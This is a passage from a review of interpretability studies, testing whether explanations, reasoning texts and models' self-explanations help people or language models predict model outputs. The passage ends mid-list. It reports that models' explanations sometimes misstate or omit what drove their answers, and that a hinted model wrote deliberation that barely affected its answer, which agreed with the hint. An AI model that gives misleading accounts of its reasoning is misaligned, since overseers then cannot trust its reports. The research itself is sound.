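Some explanations did make people better at editing reviews to change a model's output. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and listed the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake". Participants who saw these lists and highlights during practice flipped BERT's output on 31.6 percent of test reviews, even though they could no longer see the lists. The group without explanations flipped it on 12.4 percent. For the linear model, participants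 who had seen the weights during practice lowered its confidence by only about 3 points more in the test than those who had not, and it is uncertain whether that effect is real. LIME did not help people edit reviews against BERT.

### When explanations helped

The largest gains came from a study of image classifiers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested 1,150 people, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation or none. Colin, Fel and colleagues objected that Hase and Bansal's participants always made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so practice alone could have improved the later scores. The criticism is fair, but the forward test results show little sign of such an improvement.

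Participants studied five images alongside the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images, and repeated this twice with further images. The explanations were heat maps from six methods, and participants saw them only while studying. One group saw heat maps unrelated to the model, in case having any heat map to look at makes people pay more attention.

One classifier was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. People without explanations correctly predicted its outputs about 62 percent of the time, averaged over the three rounds. People shown Grad-CAM heat maps were correct 82 percent of the time. Two other methods also produced significant gains. The unrelated heat maps did not help, so the improvement came from what the useful maps showed about the model.

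A second classifier distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which most people cannot do. People predicted its outputs with about 75 percent accuracy without explanations and 85 percent with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that affect the output most. Three methods again produced significant gains, but of these only SmoothGrad had also done so for huskies and wolves. Grad-CAM did not produce a significant gain here, so a method that helps people understand one model may be much less useful for another.

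On the third task, which used images of red foxes and kit foxes, no method helped. People without explanations scored about 60 percent, and the groups with explanations averaged between 54 and 60 percent. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heat map shows which part of an image affects the model's output, but not which property of that part matters. A person who sees snow highlighted can guess that snow matters, but one who sees a fox's ear highlighted still doesn't know whether the model is using the ear's shape, size or colour.

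To test this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. The more similar the regions were, the less the explanations helped, and for the foxes the similarity was high with every method. This supports their account, but the correlation covers only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways. Standard measures of faithfulness did not explain the failure, since the methods that scored best on them were among the least useful for the dogs and the leaves.

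Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found another case where an explanation helped, and showed that the benefit can easily disappear. They asked about 1,000 people to predict a model's estimates of apartment prices in New York. The model was a formula that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some people were given a version that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others were given a version that used eight. Both versions gave the same estimates for the ordinary apartments in the test. Half of each group saw the formula.

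People who saw the two-feature formula made the most accurate predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula made the least accurate ones, worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with about 600 new people and lower prices. The eight-feature formula was a complete and faithful explanation, and people could have calculated the exact answer from it, but it apparently gave them more information than they could use.

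### Why an explanation might not help

An explanation may fail to improve predictions because it doesn't contain the necessary information. This is probably true of Chandrasekaran and colleagues' bar charts, which displayed Vicki's five highest confidence values. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict Vicki's failures from those values, and it was right only 61.43 percent of the time, barely better than always predicting that Vicki would be correct. People could hardly have learned much from the charts.

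In other cases, an explanation contains useful information but people can't use it. A program that predicted Vicki's failures from the question and the Grad-CAM map was right 73.14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a similar program that used general features of the image instead of the map. The maps seem to have contained useful information about the failures, but people who saw them did no better than people who didn't. The comparison is not entirely fair to the people, since the programs learned from far more than 50 examples.

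*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) came closest to giving people the model's actual reasoning. Its 1,000 participants worked through a model's calculations by hand to find the output for one input, then had to say what the output would be after a small change to that input. For the neural network, they could see their earlier arithmetic but had no space to redo it. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent on either question.

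Among the 930 people whose answers the researchers kept, 60 percent got the output of the neural network, which had only three units in its hidden layer, right for the original input. Only 54 percent did for the changed input, which is statistically no better than guessing. With a decision tree, where a person can follow a new path through the diagram, accuracy was 77 percent for both inputs. Carrying out every step of a calculation evidently doesn't guarantee that a person can see how changing the input will affect the result.

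A study may also be too small to detect a real benefit. Hase and Bansal's confidence intervals extend about 10 points in either direction, so an explanation that truly raised accuracy by 5 points would produce a significant result only about one time in six. To detect a 5-point gain four times out of five, they would have needed roughly eight times as many responses. Studies of that size are expensive, and Poché and colleagues note that researchers have started using language models as predictors instead of people because human studies are hard to scale up.

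### What the scores show about the reasoning

All of these studies scored people on how well they predicted the model's outputs. None asked participants to predict the model's steps or scored their descriptions of the rule it followed. Some of the results still give some evidence about whether people understood the model's reasoning.

The high scores for huskies and wolves are good evidence that people found the rule. The model got half of the images wrong, so identifying the animal would have scored only 50 percent. People probably could not have reached 82 percent without noticing that the background mattered, even if some could not have put it into words.

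Low scores are harder to interpret, because people can learn something about a model without getting better at predicting its output. The people who saw Arora and colleagues' lists of words clearly learned something about how BERT classified reviews, because they became much better at changing its output, but they were no better at predicting it. Arora and colleagues suggest that a person may know that certain words push the model towards "fake" without knowing how all the words in a review combine.

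Some of Chandrasekaran and colleagues' participants left comments about how they thought Vicki worked. One wrote that it seemed to go for the brightest colour in the picture. The researchers thought it tended to give the dominant colour, so for a small red umbrella on a grey street they would predict "grey" where the participant would predict "red". The researchers summarised the comments without scoring them. Comparing them with the model's known tendencies would have tested whether people understood its reasoning.

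## Can people tell how a model's written reasoning leads to its answer?

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, so an experimenter can ask people about those steps. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Mosh Levy, Zohar Elyoseph and Yoav Goldberg, 2025) comes closest to testing people on the reasoning itself. It asked people which earlier sentence of a reasoning text a later sentence depended on, and they did only slightly better than chance. How well this measures their understanding of the model depends on what "depended on" means in the test.

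### The deletion test

Levy and colleagues treat each sentence of the reasoning text as a step. Let *q* be the question the model has to answer, *t* the step to be explained (the target), *S* all the steps before *t*, and *c* one of those earlier steps. M(*q*, *S*) is the step that the model writes next when it continues from *q* and *S*. The target depends on *c* if deleting *c* changes the meaning of what the model writes next:

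*c* → *t* if and only if M(*q*, *S*) ≉ M(*q*, *S* without *c*)

The sign ≉ means "does not have the same meaning as". To apply the definition, the researchers took a finished reasoning text, deleted one of the sentences before the target sentence, and had the model write the target sentence again. They then restored the deleted sentence and repeated the process for each of the other earlier sentences. The model ran at temperature 0, so it always chose its most probable next word.

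The definition leaves out the sentence immediately before the target. If the experimenter deletes that sentence, the text ends one sentence earlier, and the model writes the deleted sentence again.

The reasoning texts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Anyone can download and run these models, and the method requires this kind of access because it controls the text that the model continues from. Both models solved the same 15 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems, and got all of them right. The researchers chose easy problems so that participants could concentrate on how the sentences were connected.

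Each question showed a participant the problem and the reasoning text up to the target sentence. Four of the earlier sentences were the answer options, and the correct option was the only one whose deletion changed the target. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote when the correct option was missing.

### A worked example

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to say how many metres he runs in total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the options:

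- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the fact that the target repeats. When the researchers deleted B, the model still wrote that each sprint is 60 metres, but when they deleted C, its next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find".

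The model didn't need B because the problem, which was still there after the deletion, gives the length of the sprints. C contains no information about James, but it seems to have affected what kind of sentence came next. The model went on listing the facts when C was in place and began to plan the calculation when C was deleted. Either next sentence could belong to a solution that multiplies 3 by 3 by 60 and gets 540.

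### The scores

The 80 participants, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, answered the same 50 questions and could earn a bonus for scoring well. On average they were right 29.0 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 percent. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than the others, nor did those who already knew about reasoning texts. Participants typically spent 44 seconds on a question, and those who took longer were no more accurate.

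On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, but that option was correct on only 10 of those 25 questions (40 percent). (The study's abstract gives 42 percent, which isn't possible with 25 questions.) Someone guessing at random on 25 questions would get 10 or more right about 7 percent of the time, so these shared choices may have been no better than random.

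On average, participants answered 37.8 percent of the questions about DeepSeek-R1's texts correctly, and 20.9 percent of those about Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that something in those texts led people to pick the wrong sentences. But there were only about 25 questions per model, so the difference may come from the particular questions rather than the models' writing styles.

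In the published examples, people tended to choose a sentence that supplied a fact or number used in the target. In a problem about sheep, the model calculates in the target that if Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times 20. Most people chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. Deleting that sentence made no difference, probably because the model had repeated the fact just before the target.

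### Does a low score mean that people misunderstand the model?

The sheep problem illustrates the earlier difficulty with deleting a step when another step contains the same information. Reasoning texts are full of such repetition, and the model can also refer back to the problem throughout. A participant who chose the sentence about Charleston may have been right that the model used that fact, but the answer would still count as wrong on the test.

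Repetition doesn't give people a simple rule to learn, either. In the sheep problem, the correct option was "Seattle has 20 sheep", even though that number also appears in the problem and in an earlier sentence of the reasoning.

Some of the correct options can't be justified by their content. In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the model calculated a total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" The model skipped this check when the researchers deleted the opening words of the text, "Okay, let's see," but most participants thought the check depended on the sentence that calculated the discounted price.

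Results like this may occur because the model was almost equally likely to write either sentence. At temperature 0, a model that gives one continuation a probability of 51 percent and another 49 percent will always write the first, and a trivial edit may be enough to switch them, which the test counts as dependence. A deletion that lowers the target's probability from 95 to 60 percent has a much larger effect, but the test counts it as no dependence because the model still writes the target. At temperature 0, the test therefore can't measure how large each effect is.

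The test also doesn't check whether the answer changes. In one question about a dance class, deleting a sentence changed "16 divided by 4" into the start of a multiplication by 0.25. The new sentence uses a different method but leads to the same number of students. A person who wants to know why the model gave its answer might reasonably ignore this change.

Levy and colleagues would accept much of this description. They argue that the strange dependencies are their main finding, because these show that models use language effectively but not as people do. They also argue that readers must be able to identify dependencies to read the text correctly, since a reader who is wrong about which sentences influenced which will draw wrong conclusions about the model's strategy and the information it relied on. They consider the test lenient because picking one influential sentence out of four is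 easier than finding all of them.

This argument is right about complete understanding, because someone who knew everything about how the model used its text could say what any deletion would do. It is less convincing for the kinds of understanding that most readers want. A participant could know that the model will multiply 3 by 3 by 60, predict its answer both to the original problem and to a version with four sprints instead of three, and still not guess that "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" affects the next sentence. This participant can predict the reasoning in the sense of knowing its steps and the rule behind them, but not in the sense of knowing how one sentence depends on another.

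The participants also had no practice phase, unlike the people who learned to predict Vicki, the model that answered questions about pictures. They had to predict how an unusual intervention would affect a model without having seen any examples of its effects. Their accuracy did not clearly improve over the 50 questions.

The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Untrained readers cannot predict how deleting a sentence from a reasoning text will change a later sentence. This matters to an engineer who hopes to correct a model's behaviour by editing its reasoning, or to an auditor who blames a bad decision on one sentence. The study doesn't show that people are equally bad at seeing which parts of the text led to the answer.

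### Measuring a step's effect on the answer

*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a September 2026 study by Kevin Du and colleagues, measures the effect of a step on the final answer. It borrows a quantity called advantage from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Stop the model partway through its reasoning text, and let V be the probability that it will reach its original answer if it continues from there. Then add the step that it actually wrote next, and let Q be the probability that it will reach that answer now. The step's advantage is the difference:

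A = Q − V

The researchers estimated both probabilities by resampling, or running the model many times from the same point with the randomness on. Suppose the model reaches its original answer in 26 of 50 runs started just before a step and in 47 of 50 runs started just after it. Then V is 0.52, Q is 0.94, and the step's advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. A negative advantage means the step made the original answer less likely.

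Those are roughly the figures for one step in a competition geometry problem. The model wrote "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", found that it had given a coordinate the wrong sign, and became far more likely to reach its final answer. Earlier in the same text it had written "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." That step did not change the probability. Both steps introduce a check in similar words, so a reader would have little reason to think that only one of them mattered. The check on point A is more specific, but many specific checks also find no errors.

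Fifty runs give only a rough estimate. Comparing two sets of 50 can reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more, and Du and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 runs at every step. They instead looked for stretches of text where the probability stayed about level and pooled the runs from each stretch. They called a step consequential if the probability jumped there and the jump was very likely to be larger than 10 points.

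Advantage and deletion can give opposite results for the same step. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it is certain to get right. The solution requires the value of each part of the expression, but the step that works out those values has an advantage of zero because the model would always have worked them out.

The mathematics shows how this happens. V is an average over everything the model might write next, including the step it did write. If *p* is the probability of writing that step, and B is the chance of reaching the original answer after some other step, then:

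V = *p* × Q + (1 − *p*) × B

A = Q − V = (1 − *p*) × (Q − B)

Suppose the model has a 90 percent chance of writing a certain step. It reaches its answer 95 percent of the time after writing that step, and 45 percent of the time after writing something else. The step makes a difference of 50 percentage points compared with the alternatives, but its advantage is only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Advantage measures how much the model's chance of reaching the answer changed from just before the step to just after it, not whether the model could have reached the answer without the step.

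Advantage is the better measure for finding out when the answer was decided, because it keeps the text the model actually wrote and measures the size of its effect on the answer. Deletion is more relevant to whether the text would still work with a sentence missing.

### Many steps do not affect the answer

Du and colleagues applied this to three small Qwen3 models on 180 mathematics problems, ranging from GSM8K to competition questions. They mostly turned the long reasoning mode off, because the models then still wrote out steps, but far fewer. Consequential steps were rare. For the smallest model, they made up about 2 percent of steps with the mode off and about 0.5 percent with it on.

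Often this was because the model was already likely to get the answer right before it wrote anything. With reasoning mode on, 61 percent of the smallest model's responses were more likely than not to end in the correct answer at every point from the first step on. In such cases, there may be no decisive step for a reader to find.

A hint in the prompt can have a similar effect. The researchers gave the smallest model 100 stories in which someone asks whether they behaved badly, all chosen because most readers had said yes. With no hint, 58 percent of the reasoning texts contained at least one consequential step. When the researchers added a hint that an expert thought the story's author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the expert 95 percent of the time, and only 15 percent of the texts contained a consequential step. The model still wrote several paragraphs weighing the arguments,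 but in most cases they did little to change the answer it was heading towards.

This also bears on the deletion study. Du and colleagues found fewer consequential steps on easy problems, and correct solutions to GSM8K problems very often had none. Levy and colleagues used GSM8K problems that their models always solved, so many of the sentences in their questions probably had no noticeable effect on the final answer. The comparison is uncertain because their models were different and larger. But people may have been trying to identify the causes of changes that made no difference to the result.

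### Can a reader find the steps that matter?

Du and colleagues then tested whether the text of a response shows which steps are consequential. They asked language models, which they call judges, to estimate the advantage of a single step, given the problem, its correct answer and the full response. No people took part in this test, so the results show only how well some language models can read reasoning texts.

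The judges were bad at ranking consequential steps above the others. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one would score about 0.02 because so few steps are consequential. The researchers calculated a realistic maximum of about 0.6, because the advantages used as ground truth are themselves estimates from a limited number of runs. The best judge, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.065 on problems from the main datasets and 0.080 on a separate dataset.

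The researchers trained versions of the same models, called critics, on steps whose effects had already been measured, and this helped considerably. The table covers new responses to problems from the main datasets and shows how often the steps that the critics ranked in the top 0.5 percent were consequential.

| Response ended in | Top-ranked steps that were consequential | Realistic maximum |
|---|---|---|
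| A wrong answer | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| A correct answer | 8–16% | 72% |

The critics found the most important steps in wrong responses almost as well as the measurements allow. This may be partly because the models often produced a wrong answer suddenly at the end, so a critic could do well by picking the step that states the answer. In correct responses, the critics mostly missed the important steps, which were the ones where the model worked out how to solve the problem.

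The improvement from training resembles the Vicki result, where people learned from feedback but not from explanations. People might also learn to recognise some of the consequential steps from seeing the measured effects of many others. But critics trained on thousands of steps still fell far short of the maximum for correct responses, and larger critics did little better than small ones. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the text contains only part of the information about which steps matter. The rest would have to come from running the model.

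### What people do with reasoning texts

Most other studies in which people read written reasoning ask them to solve a problem or judge whether the model's answer is correct. Neither task requires them to predict what the model will do. For example, a chemist can recognise a wrong answer to a chemistry question without knowing anything about the model that gave it.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic questions like those used in American law school admissions, along with an AI assistant that answered five correctly. One group saw only the assistant's answers, one saw its full reasoning before each answer, and one saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer. Afterwards, people estimated how many questions they had got right.

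| Out of 10 questions | Answer only | Full reasoning text | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number correct | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Average estimate of own score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |

All three groups overestimated how well they did, and the group with the full text did so the most. Its members' estimates were no higher than those of people who saw only the answer, but they did worse on the questions without noticing.

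The reasoning text may not have caused the lower scores. The group that saw it used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5, which the other two groups used, doesn't reveal its full reasoning. The researchers chose questions on which both models had the same score, but the smaller model's text may have been harder to follow. People in this group also saw the model's answer only if they pressed a button. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries didn't significantly change people's scores or overconfidence, but they raised people's trust in the assistant.

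Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily check the answers themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. Five groups of 25 people saw different explanations or none. Two of the groups saw arguments about the answer that a different model had written after seeing it, so these arguments could not show how DeepSeek-R1 had reached it.

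| People saw the answer and | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The figures for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns, since half of the answers were wrong. Compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing the reasoning text raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and acceptance of wrong answers by only 2. This is weak evidence for Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning texts persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The study's own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 42 percent in the group that saw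 the reasoning text and highest, at 47 percent, in the group that saw no explanation.

The study is also small, with about 100 judgements behind each figure in the first two columns, so a difference between groups of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. But people with the reasoning text still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They also rated the reasoning texts and summaries as less helpful than the other explanations for understanding how the model reached its answer.

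Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text. The model produces its answer at least partly from the full text, so a summary may leave out sentences that affected the answer.

### Finding errors and following the structure

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. They prompted GPT-5 to solve the same problems in six formats:

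- an answer with no written reasoning
- ordinary step-by-step reasoning
- the reasoning behind the most common answer from several attempts, with a score for how often the attempts agreed
- a plan followed by its execution
- a series of smaller problems
- a general template followed by its application to the problem

The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, so that people would compare the presentation rather than the quality of the answers. They then inserted a single mistake, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the texts. The 50 participants had to say whether a text contained an error and, if so, where.

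People preferred the plans and the series of smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in ordinary step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they more often reported errors in texts that had none, and they tended to trust the answer without wanting to check it. Hase and Bansal similarly found that higher ratings of explanations were not associated with better predictions. In this study, the researchers added the errors after GPT-5 had written the texts, so finding them shows that people can check an argument but doesn't show how GPT-5 reasons.

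Lim and colleagues also asked participants to identify the key step in a text, the point where the approach changed, and the step that supported another step. The last question concerns how the argument fits together, which makes it different from Levy and colleagues' question, although the two sound similar. Lim and colleagues say they do not treat the texts as faithful records of the model's computation. In the sprint problem, a person could correctly say that the restatement of the problem supports the sentence about 60 metres, even though the model would still write that sentence if the restatement were deleted.

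*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides a long reasoning text into labelled phases and displays them as an interactive chart. In a test with 18 people, participants summarised the model's strategy more accurately with the charts than with the raw text, and found the task less tiring. Felder and colleagues don't claim that the text matches what happens inside the model, and if it doesn't, a clearer chart will only help people understand the text. Similarly, *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewrites reasoning to suit the people reading it and measures how well they can check and correct the answers.

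Reasoning text that is useful for training a model may be hard for people to understand. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) trained models on several kinds of reasoning text and asked 100 people to rate how easy each kind was to understand. Models trained on the long texts from DeepSeek-R1 were the most accurate, but people rated those texts the least interpretable.

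Bhambri and colleagues also trained models to break questions into small steps that a program could check, so they could compare the correctness of the steps with that of the answer. Correct reasoning led to a correct answer on only 28 percent of the test problems, and incorrect reasoning did not necessarily make the answers worse. With models like these, a reader could find no mistakes in the steps and still be wrong to assume that the answer follows from them.

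## Does a model's own explanation help predict its answers to changed questions?

A language model asked why it gave an answer will usually write a fluent and sensible explanation. That explanation helps with prediction only if it contains information about how the model will answer other questions. Researchers have mostly tested this by having other language models make the predictions. In the largest study, those models' accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with the explanations. In a smaller study, people's accuracy rose by only 2 points.

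### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues were the first to apply the counterfactual test to explanations that language models write in their own words, in a study they released in 2023 and published in 2024. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answer and explain yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a collection in which each question requires several facts. For each explanation, language models then wrote ten related questions. Three people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each of these. The researchers dropped the questions for which it implied nothing and compared the remaining predictions with the task model's answers. They calculated two scores:

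precision = share of the remaining questions on which the task model's answer matches the prediction

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of the remaining questions

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, and is then asked whether penguins, sparrows, parrots and bats can fly. The explanation implies a "yes" for the first three but doesn't imply an answer for bats, so the researchers would drop that question. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and parrots but "no" for penguins, the explanation's precision is 2/3.

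One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of different words they contain, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can sparrows fly?" share one word out of three, and so do the other pairs, so the explanation's generality is also 2/3 (1 − 1/3). If the model had explained that eagles have strong wings, the related questions might have been "Can bald eagles fly?" and "Can golden eagles fly?". These share two words out of four, so the generality would be 1/2. This explanation would probably be perfectly precise, but a reader would learn little about the model from it. In practice, Chen and colleagues found no relationship between precision and generality.

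Real explanations failed in similar ways. GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. When the researchers asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, GPT-4 answered "no".

On the StrategyQA questions, average precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5's explanations and 82.5 percent for GPT-4's. On a second task, choosing which of two replies to a post people had preferred, average precision was 86 and 92 percent, but GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people. Precision did not clearly differ between reasoning written before the answer and justifications written afterwards.

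People also rated how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent they seemed. Among four explanations for the same question, the more plausible ones were no more precise (the correlation was about 0.02, where 1 is a perfect relationship). Different people's ratings correlated at about 0.39, so the ratings weren't just noise. Chen and colleagues therefore doubt that training models to write explanations people approve of would make the explanations more precise.

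Precision has no baseline, and the two models answered about 76 percent of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, so a reader might have predicted many of their answers without the explanations. But the explanations did affect the predictions, since precision fell from 83 to 38 percent when the researchers made the models justify the answer they had rejected.

Another difficulty is that people disagreed about what an explanation implied. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some readers thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model evidently compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't, since the explanation doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks. Mayne and colleagues object that such questions mainly test whether the predictor knows what the model believes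 about the world.

### A test of eighteen models

Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the details of a case and keeping the question the same. Their seven datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving a company, income, bank marketing, and dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Every question has two possible answers. For example, the model has to predict whether a man in his forties with chest pain, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure has heart disease.

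In six of the datasets, the changed case is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Using real records avoids impossible combinations, such as the breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40, produced by an earlier method that changes one feature at a time. The researchers generated the driving dilemmas by computer and varied who was in each group. They used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset.

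The 18 task models, all released in 2025, came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five language models, four of which were also task models, served as predictors. Each predicted the task model's answer to the changed case once without the task model's explanation and once with it.

The researchers also calculated a normalised gain, which is the gain as a share of the largest gain still possible:

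normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors' average accuracy rose from 72.50 to 82.05 percent. Their mistakes fell from 275 to about 180 in every 1,000 predictions, a drop of about 35 percent ((0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.347).

The table shows the results for five of the task models, including the ones with the smallest and largest gains.

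| Task model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |

All 18 models' explanations helped predict their answers to changed questions. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more useful explanations, but the commercial models showed no such trend. Explanations from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, improved predictions the most. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer made its explanations slightly more useful, but doing the same for GPT-5.2 had no clear effect.

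Solving the questions itself would not have made a predictor very accurate, because the task models answered only about 58 percent of the original questions correctly (excluding the driving dilemmas, which have no correct answers). The size of the gain from explanations depended on the predictor. The three open models gained 11 to 12 points, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which were more accurate to begin with, gained about 5.

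The normalised gain also varied by subject, averaging 43 percent for diabetes but only 6 percent for the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the explanations of all four Gemma 3 models made the predictions worse.

### Does it matter which model wrote the explanation?

Any sensible explanation might help the predictor by giving it more information, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains, averaged over the three best models in each family.

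| Task models | With their own explanations | With other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family. The differences are statistically significant but small, as the other models' explanations produced between 88 and 95 percent of the gain that self-explanations did.

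In one case where it did matter which model wrote the explanation, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's mentioned the low salary, junior position, age and education. In the changed case, the employee had been there longer and had more education, and GPT-5.2 predicted that the employee would stay. All five predictors got this answer right with GPT-5.2's explanation and wrong with Claude's.

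Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outside observer lacks. A model could get this knowledge by rereading its reasoning text, but the Gemma 3 models' own explanations had an advantage even though these models don't write reasoning text. The advantage could also arise more simply, without the model having any access to how it reached its answer. For example, a model that treats a short time at a company as the main sign that someone will leave may emphasise it both when it predicts and when it explains.

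### Explanations that pointed the wrong way

For 5 to 15 percent of the pairs, depending on the task model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The rate was 15 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 6 to 9 percent for the commercial models they list. "Misleading" is too strong for some of these cases, because the predictors might have been wrong without the explanation too.

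In one of the driving dilemmas, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. A reader who believed this explanation would have expected the car to continue again when the men and women changed places, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. The rule "spare the women" fits both choices, while the principle GPT-5.2 gave fits only the first. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

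Two choices are not enough to show that GPT-5.2 follows that rule, since it might choose differently on another run. In a different dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, its explanation was that it chose arbitrarily because the question required a choice. Even if this explanation was accurate, it could not have helped anyone predict the next choice.

To measure the effect of randomness, the researchers ran two of the task models many times on each changed case and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always guessed the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, this predictor would have a normalised gain of 78 percent, compared with 36 percent with the explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91 and 35 percent. Randomness therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the remaining errors.

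Explanations could also fail by omitting details that affected the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not mention race or marital status when it explained one income prediction, but its prediction changed when these details did. Across the income questions, highly misleading explanations were no more common when the changed case differed in race, sex or age, but were more common when it differed in education or occupation, which are more relevant to income. The omission therefore does not seem to reflect a general pattern of concealing bias.

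### Reasoning texts helped less than short explanations

The explanations in these tests were short accounts written for a reader. In an appendix, Mayne and colleagues replaced these explanations with the reasoning texts of the six Qwen 3 models for three of the predictors. The reasoning texts also improved predictions, but less than the explanations did.

This may be surprising, since the reasoning text helped produce the answer. One likely reason is length, as the reasoning texts averaged 722 words and the explanations 135. The researchers had also asked the models to name the important features in their explanations, but not in their reasoning texts. A predictor with only the reasoning text had to work out which considerations had mattered, and the deletion experiments by Levy and colleagues suggest that this is hard for people too.

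### People gained less than language models

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a January 2026 study by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, tested people as well as language models. The 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models frequently. They saw a StrategyQA question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of the original answer.

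The researchers thought that the results might depend on how the questions were changed. They had three language models write related questions freely, as Chen and colleagues had done, and also made four kinds of controlled edit:

- replacing a key term, so that "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" asks about a sports car
- changing a quantity, so that "Do all birds fly?" asks about some birds
- adding background facts to the question
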